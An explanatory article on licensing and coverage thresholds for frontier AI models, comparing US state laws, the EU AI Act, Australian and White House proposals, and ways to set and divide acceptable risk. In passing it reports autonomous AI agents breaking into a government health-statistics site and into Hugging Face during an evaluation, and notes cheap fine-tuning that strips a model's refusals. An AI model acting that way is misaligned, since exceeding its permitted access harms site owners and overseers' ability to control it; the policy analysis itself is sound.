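# Government licensing thresholds for frontier AI models and competition within them

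## What a licensing threshold is and where the law stands

A licensing threshold is a safety requirement that a developer must meet to get the government licence it legally needs to train, use or release a powerful AI model. Licensing proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of their time. Only a few firms build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to release a frontier model, although both have rules that superficially resemble licensing.

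The word "threshold" can refer to either a coverage threshold or a safety requirement. A coverage threshold determines which models or developers the rules apply to. It might be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or on the developer's revenue. A safety requirement is the level of safety that a covered model or developer must show to obtain or keep the licence. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as numbers, but a rule that covers every model above a certain amount of compute does not specify how safe those models must be.

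A town's building code sets both coverage and safety requirements. It usually requires a permit for a block of flats but not for a garden shed. For the flats, it also fixes the load each floor must bear and the number of exits. Within those limits, the architect may choose brick or timber, and builders compete on price, looks and location. The compliance envelope is the range of products and practices that satisfy the safety requirements, within which firms are free to compete. For an AI developer, it would include any mix of safeguards that reached the required level, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft. The firm could then compete on ability, speed and price, much as it does now. Safety is harder to verify for AI than for buildings, because engineers can calculate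 whether a floor will hold, but nobody has an equally settled way to calculate whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

Under a licensing rule, a developer must make its case to an official and get approval before releasing a model. Under a disclosure rule, the developer files or publishes information and proceeds on its own timetable; the regulator can punish a false or missing document but does not rule on whether the model is safe enough. Certification is a finding by an authorised body that a product or firm meets a stated standard. Where certification is voluntary, a firm may still sell an uncertified product, but if a statute makes a certificate a condition of sale, it is in effect a licence. A rating informs buyers or restricts an audience, as film age ratings do, without necessarily keeping anything off the market.

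### From the 2023 proposals to the state laws

Licensing became a prominent proposal for AI in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery favoured rules for particular uses of AI instead. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what firms were building, and some means of enforcing the standards. Its options for enforcement included licensing and giving enforcement powers to a supervisory authority. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing regime in their outline for legislation.

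OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but politics has since shifted sharply away from licensing, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The most ambitious state bill, California's SB 1047, did not require a licence, but it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In CSIS's reading, the most demanding state proposals failed, and the ones that passed match what the industry already does.

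A proposal close to licensing resurfaced for a few weeks in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, responded that the White House was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme instead. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. If those firms began holding models back until the government was satisfied, the result would be de facto licensing, in which developers wait for permission that no law requires.

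### The law as of December 2026

Three American states have similar frontier AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. It must also involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades human control.

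Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set risk thresholds, what they do when a model reaches one, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state sets the threshold for coverage but, unlike under licensing, largely leaves the level of safety to each developer, which writes its own risk thresholds. Two developers could therefore publish quite different tolerances for the same danger and both comply. New York's attorney general can penalise a firm for breaking its own framework, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

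*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a deliberate way of gathering evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the claims. The report treats the law as a first step. It warns that moving faster could entrench policies that do not work, though it grants that delay leaves society exposed.

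One New York provision reads like a licence but only requires registration. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to Wiley, the statement must list the company's names, its addresses and the owners of 5% or more of it, so a developer can meet the requirement even if its model is unsafe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file and up to $3 million for later ones, and the state's new oversight office can add $1,000 a day.

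Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills contained similar clauses, but the final texts did not, according to CSIS. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the Illinois version passed the House 110 to 0 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The objection has some force, because auditors will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, and a developer that faithfully follows a weak one would pass. Illinois has also tried to stop a later federal rule from weakening the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine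 notes that a developer may satisfy the state by following an equivalent federal standard only if that standard includes audits at least as rigorous.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act's wording on these duties is broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signatories commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

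| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Code) |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | Annual audit from 2028 | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |
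| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer, within the Code's process |
| General licence before release | No | No | No | No |

Australia may adopt stricter rules. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, got into a government website that publishes Medicare health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and the slow response, according to the Associated Press story *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, published by Boston 25 News. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Frontier AI companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent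 evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with changes to the rules.

So far, the government has described these duties and the penalties for breaching them, but no step at which an official grants permission. The ministers' statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, does apply the duties to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia", which sounds like a condition of entry. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what remains undecided, including the coverage threshold, the size of the penalties and the start date. The law firm Gadens, in *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, expects legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027. A parliamentary committee has since recommended placing evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". It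 also recommended a licence, but for large data centres, under standards for power, water and location, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains.

At the federal level, the United States so far has bills in Congress and a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, which commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks independently,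 and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The Accord creates no legal duty. It does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as reported in Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally" binding and said the industry would police itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

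On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For the technical controls, only "a roadmap and timeline" is due in December, according to the longer extract in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. None of the published milestones sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

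### The case for licensing and the case against it

People who favour licensing argue that the worst harms would fall on outsiders and could not be undone. OpenAI took this side in 2023, and Hassett's short-lived plan had a similar rationale. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", but he was defending outside evaluation, which can exist without a licence. New York's act illustrates the difficulty with punishing firms after the event. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the property damage that counts as catastrophic starts above $1 billion. Victims might win more in court, but only from a company that survived the disaster. With an open-weight model, a regulator may have no later chance to act, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Altman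 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still press for government guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal, which is a looser request than the one Altman made to the Senate.

Opponents think licensing would hold back innovation and might not improve safety much. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, calls "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Trump argues that the United States cannot let China take the lead. Newsom's veto message warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. TechNet's objection to the Illinois audits would apply more strongly to a licence, because an official would be refusing permission based on a judgement with no agreed standard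 behind it. Better testing would answer much of this, but not the objection of Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who argued in 2023 that licensing would crush innovation and that some large companies welcomed the fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source developers. Even a well-designed licence takes money and staff to obtain, and the firms already at the frontier have the most of both.

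## Which models and developers need a licence

The cost of a licence burdens small firms most, so it matters a great deal where lawmakers set the coverage threshold. They can base it on training compute, training cost, revenue, research spending, measured capability or an official's decision about a particular model. *California SB 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and gives it useful criteria for doing so. A developer should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law covers it. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

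No available test does all of that and also identifies the dangerous models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise governments to decide first what a policy is for, and to be ready to change both the metric and its cutoff value.

### Training compute

Regulators would ideally cover models based on what they can do, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it. Governments therefore use training compute as a proxy, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres that few firms can afford. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train,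 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring the Act's heaviest duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates the total before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A US Senate bill would require federal testing of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold California uses, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

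For a standard language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, one formula gives a good estimate:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (fragment of text): two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but little more than a third of California's, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is about this size, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*.

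An inspector can check the figure against the hardware using the guidelines' other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the model in the example needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 12 weeks. A run of that size shows up in electricity bills and cloud invoices, so a developer would struggle to hide a large understatement. Small errors matter only near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may really have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

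Developers must also know which compute to count. The European Commission includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments whose results it discards, and research that only taught its staff something. California's total covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

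Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, so a compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the EU's lower threshold, though the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. The small, specialised models that worried Newsom could fall far below every threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

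A fixed compute threshold also captures more models over time. At least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI research cited in Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026). By 2030, a projected 357 models will exceed the lower threshold and 239 the higher one, so neither would single out the frontier. The Commission can raise the EU's threshold without a new Act. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

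### Later training, distillation and run-time compute

Developers can now make a model much more capable after its main training run, with fairly little compute. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change what a model does without pushing it over a compute threshold. The EU and California both count this later training, but it may add little to the total. A developer with a model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, end up with a much stronger model, and still be below California's threshold.

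Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, leaves a wider gap. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model towards the new model's total. Suppose a firm trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rival's trillion-parameter model generates one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the data are private, the firm also counts 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generating them. The total of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well under the EU's threshold, even if the rival's model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The smaller model may still acquire the ability that worried the regulator, though it will not match the larger one at everything.

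The EU's compute total covers work done before deployment, and California's covers training and modification, so neither includes the compute used to run a finished model. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it reasons at length, tries many answers, or runs as several cooperating copies. The same model can therefore perform quite differently for a customer who spends a cent on a question and one who spends $1,000.

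Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that major advances in algorithms, or in training across many sites, would weaken the case for compute thresholds. De Mooy would keep compute as a first screen and add tests for dangerous abilities and checks for material changes after training. Screening seems the best remaining use for compute, because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test, which gives the regulator time to prepare.

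### Training cost, revenue and research spending

Some proposals set the threshold in dollars instead. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to make large AI companies maintain shutdown controls, covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the price, so a company with its own chips could not claim a lower cost than one that rented them. A developer can forecast its computing use before training, but it also needs the official price to know whether the bill would cover its system.

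The amount of computing needed to reach a cost threshold depends on the price of computing. If an hour on an H100 cost $2 and the chip ran at half its peak speed, $100 million would buy about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $1 an hour, it would buy 1.8 × 10²⁶. Falling prices would therefore raise the threshold in FLOP without any decision by an official. The test would still cover the biggest spenders, but it would exempt models as capable as those it had covered a few years earlier. The bill also refers to computing used to "develop" a system and has no list of exclusions like the EU's, so failed experiments might count.

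Revenue is a poor guide to danger, and lawmakers use it mainly to spare small firms. It is easy to check where a company already has audited accounts, but the figure is available only after the year ends. California's $500 million test counts everything a developer and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would immediately be a "large" developer. The Kill Switch Act has a similar figure but counts only revenue from the covered technology, so a rich company would be exempt until its AI product earned $500 million in a year. The bill would not cover a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. In California, that start-up would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would not need a safety framework.

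A threshold based on research spending would cover more of these start-ups. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A laboratory funded by investors could meet the spending test before it had any customers. The company would know its budget in advance, but a regulator would need access to private accounts and a rule about what counts as AI research. Chip design and data-centre leases are obvious points of dispute. A laboratory with low spending and little revenue would still be exempt, even if its model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposal would cover Anthropic and exempt small developers, so it avoids the usual charge that large firms want regulation in order to burden small ones.

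### Measured capability and designation by an official

A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly, but a developer cannot be sure of the result until there is a model to test. Testing also needs skilled staff and access to the model. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary federal scheme in June 2026, requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. According to the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A distilled model is not exempt just because its training used little compute. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, however, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered.

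De Mooy objects that developers cannot predict whether a secret test will cover them. Export controls offer an alternative, since the US government has for decades published limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of hardware, while keeping its own methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because developers cannot tell a model's hacking ability from its architecture the way a manufacturer can tell a chip's speed from its design. Officials could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger coverage and the evidence they require, as De Mooy proposes.

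The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. This keeps coverage close to the frontier, but a model that could help to build a weapon is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a stronger one. A licensing law concerned with particular harms would do better to set a fixed capability threshold for each harm.

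Officials can also designate models individually. The Commission may add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those at the frontier. This can cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold, provided officials know it exists. However, they must assess each model separately, and the developer may not know whether its model is covered until they decide. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Sexton favours a similar power for the US government, with advice from its own model testers. In the EU, the internal note reported by LexisNexis gave low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk.

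A developer whose model is above the EU's threshold can argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to comply in the meantime. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe. A licensing law should also rule out that argument, because otherwise a developer could avoid a safety inspection by claiming that its model is safe.

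| Rule | Test of the model | Test of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties | Law |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Proposal |
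| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Bill |
| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | None | Voluntary scheme |

### Regulating models or companies

A rule can cover a particular model, or a company and everything it does. Covering models lets a rule apply to a dangerous model no matter who built it, without also covering a large firm's harmless products. But the regulator has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model, so a new version does not count as a new model.

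Many dangers come from the company, however. Thieves can steal weights from a badly guarded server, and managers can ignore a warning from their own testers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the systems it uses only internally. Sexton notes that model-based rules also miss agent products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which combine a model with tools for operating a computer and pose risks that the model alone does not. Company-based rules would cover these products and give a firm less reason to trim a model to fit under a threshold, but they could miss a small company with one very dangerous model.

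California combines criteria for models with criteria for developers. A licensing law could go further by basing a company's licence on its security and management, and requiring separate approval for each covered model based on the dangers it poses.

The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes licensing data centres as well as developers. Developers would need a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence. The compute threshold is very low. About 100 H100 chips reach it at their rated speed, and they would need more than three years at that speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. Most of the operators covered could never train a frontier model alone. The low threshold would make it harder to split a large training run among many small sites, but it would also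 create a great deal of paperwork.

### Open-weight, foreign, modified and unreleased models

The EU's rules still apply to a model whose weights are published. Developers of smaller open models can skip some documentation if anyone may use, change and share the model without paying. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also reports. The developer remains responsible even when it uploads the weights to another company's site. California's definition of deployment likewise includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

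The Kill Switch Act would cover fewer open-weight developers. It would apply only to companies that run the technology, offer it through a hosted service or similar means, and earn at least $500 million from it, so a developer that only published weights would be exempt. A cloud company that sold access to the same model might be covered, but shutting down its service would not affect copies elsewhere.

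The EU's duties also apply to foreign developers that supply models there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for European customers takes on the duties instead. The EU's 2026 amendments did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review, and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, for information about safety and security. Arab48 reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October, and that the requests did not in themselves mean that anyone had broken the law.

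Fines do little to deter a foreign developer with no business in Europe. Belfield proposes that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and eventually refuse to export chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. This is more practical than it sounds because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. These controls would be less effective against a model distilled on modest hardware.

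The EU's coverage is weakest for modified models. A company that alters someone else's model becomes responsible for it only in exceptional cases, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* as modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same formula, fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Officials might still have room to act, because the guidelines call the fraction "indicative" and are meant to capture modifications that significantly change a model's abilities or risk. But the Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

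California's definition of a frontier developer has a similar gap. It covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of compute, which on a natural reading leaves out a firm that lightly modifies another firm's model. ControlAI would require an application licence for products built on a licensed model, and would approve them automatically if they added no significant capability. Read literally, this rule could approve a version whose only change was the removal of the model's safeguards.

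Rules about release are even harder to apply to models that never leave the company. Under the EU guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that a laboratory used only to speed up its own research would probably not be covered. California's rules handle internal use better because they apply from the start of training and require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

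In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent using an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would apply to such a breach. As drafted, it probably would not, because it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

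## How the required level of safety is set

Once a model crosses a coverage threshold, the regulator still has to decide how safe it must be. Setting a standard that an inspector can check takes four steps. First, someone decides the highest probability of a given disaster that society will accept. Analysts then work out which abilities would let a model cause that disaster. Next, they estimate which safeguards would reduce the risk to the accepted level. Finally, the regulator writes a test and sets the passing result.

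Incident records, attack simulations and trials with experts can inform the last three steps. The first step is a value judgement, because no experiment can determine whether better medicine is worth a 1% chance of a disaster.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that elected ministers set the required level of safety. The report puts undefined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British safeguards. The government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence and a new regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. At present, each company applies its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. OpenAI told the committee that it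 had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. That decision may well have been right, but OpenAI also set the standard for refusals itself.

A risk limit needs two numbers, one for the size of the harm and one for its probability. Current laws mostly supply the first. The American state laws define catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 casualties. In 2024 a House of Lords committee set a much higher threshold of more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, as the law firm Burges Salmon reported. Neither definition sets a maximum probability for such an event. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which leaves an official to decide what "significant" means.

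### Dividing a risk limit among developers

Suppose Parliament accepts a 1% chance per year of a particular disaster, and five licensed developers each carry an equal and independent share of the risk. If *p* is each developer's yearly chance of causing the disaster and *n* is the number of developers, the chance that at least one of them causes it is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the total is 1% and *n* is five, the limit for each developer is about 0.2%. With ten developers, it falls to 0.1%. Each licence must therefore become stricter as more firms enter the market, even if the models do not change.

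Inspectors can't observe a risk of 0.2% a year directly, so analysts have to convert it into a requirement for safeguards. For example, if 40 capable groups a year tried to use each developer's model for the attack, and each group had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success without safeguards, each model would create a yearly risk of about 2%. To reduce that risk to 0.2%, the model's safeguards would have to stop nine in ten attempts. The regulator could make that rate the pass mark in a trial with skilled attackers.

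| Licensed developers | Yearly risk allowed for each | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 97.5% |

When a new developer enters the market, the regulator could tighten the requirement for every firm, which would punish firms that had done nothing wrong, or it could leave existing licences alone and let the total risk rise. It could also set the requirement for ten developers from the start, even if only five exist. That would be stricter than necessary at first, but firms could predict what they would have to meet. Unlicensed and foreign models also count towards the 1%, so a realistic regulator would reserve part of it for them.

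The formula assumes that the firms' risks are independent, but dividing the limit by the number of firms keeps the chance of at least one disaster within the limit even if they are not. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The division may be too cautious, however. Developers use similar methods, so one undiscovered flaw might affect all of them at once, which would make the chance of at least one disaster lower than the formula gives.

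The sum helps only if each firm's figure allows for what the others do, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. If five models each independently let through one attempt in ten, someone who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help from at least one. Holding that chance to 10% would require each model to let through only about 2% of attempts. Competition can also raise each firm's own risk if it leads managers to cut testing short.

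### Why company thresholds cannot be compared

Developers already work through part of this chain themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. For example, according to the LessWrong summary *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model that crossed a threshold to have a specified tier of safeguards and a report approved by the chief executive and the board.

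In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of the thresholds and found that they look alike, but that differences emerge when two of them are applied to the same model.

| Company and date of policy | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
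| OpenAI ("High" level), April 2025 | Removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, February and April 2026 | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on real-world harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Companies also rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Anthropic has conceded that the wording of its biological thresholds is hard to apply. It said that, if the higher of the two were read literally, "many models already" gave significant help, and that it would probably revise the text.

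Anterola and colleagues try to translate these thresholds into one unit, expected harm:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attacker and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

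For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, this method gives about $68 billion a year in extra cyber harm under public access, on top of the roughly $500 billion that criminals cause without AI. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The method is more persuasive than these figures, because the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and the $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion benchmark is also odd, because it comes from California's definition of a single catastrophe, whereas almost three quarters of the $68 billion comes from a year of phishing and other low-skill attacks.

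The proposed cyber threshold sensibly does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using no more than 100 million tokens. No model managed this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview in six out of ten. The rule uses a statistical lower bound that is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering it, but the bound rises above zero after a single success, so one success would still be enough. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, because more attempts make the rule stricter.

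OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and introduced the safeguards its policy prescribed. Mythos Preview was better at the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing in it. Anthropic restricted the model's release anyway. Customers may have been just as safe as a result, but a regulator could not have held Anthropic to that choice.

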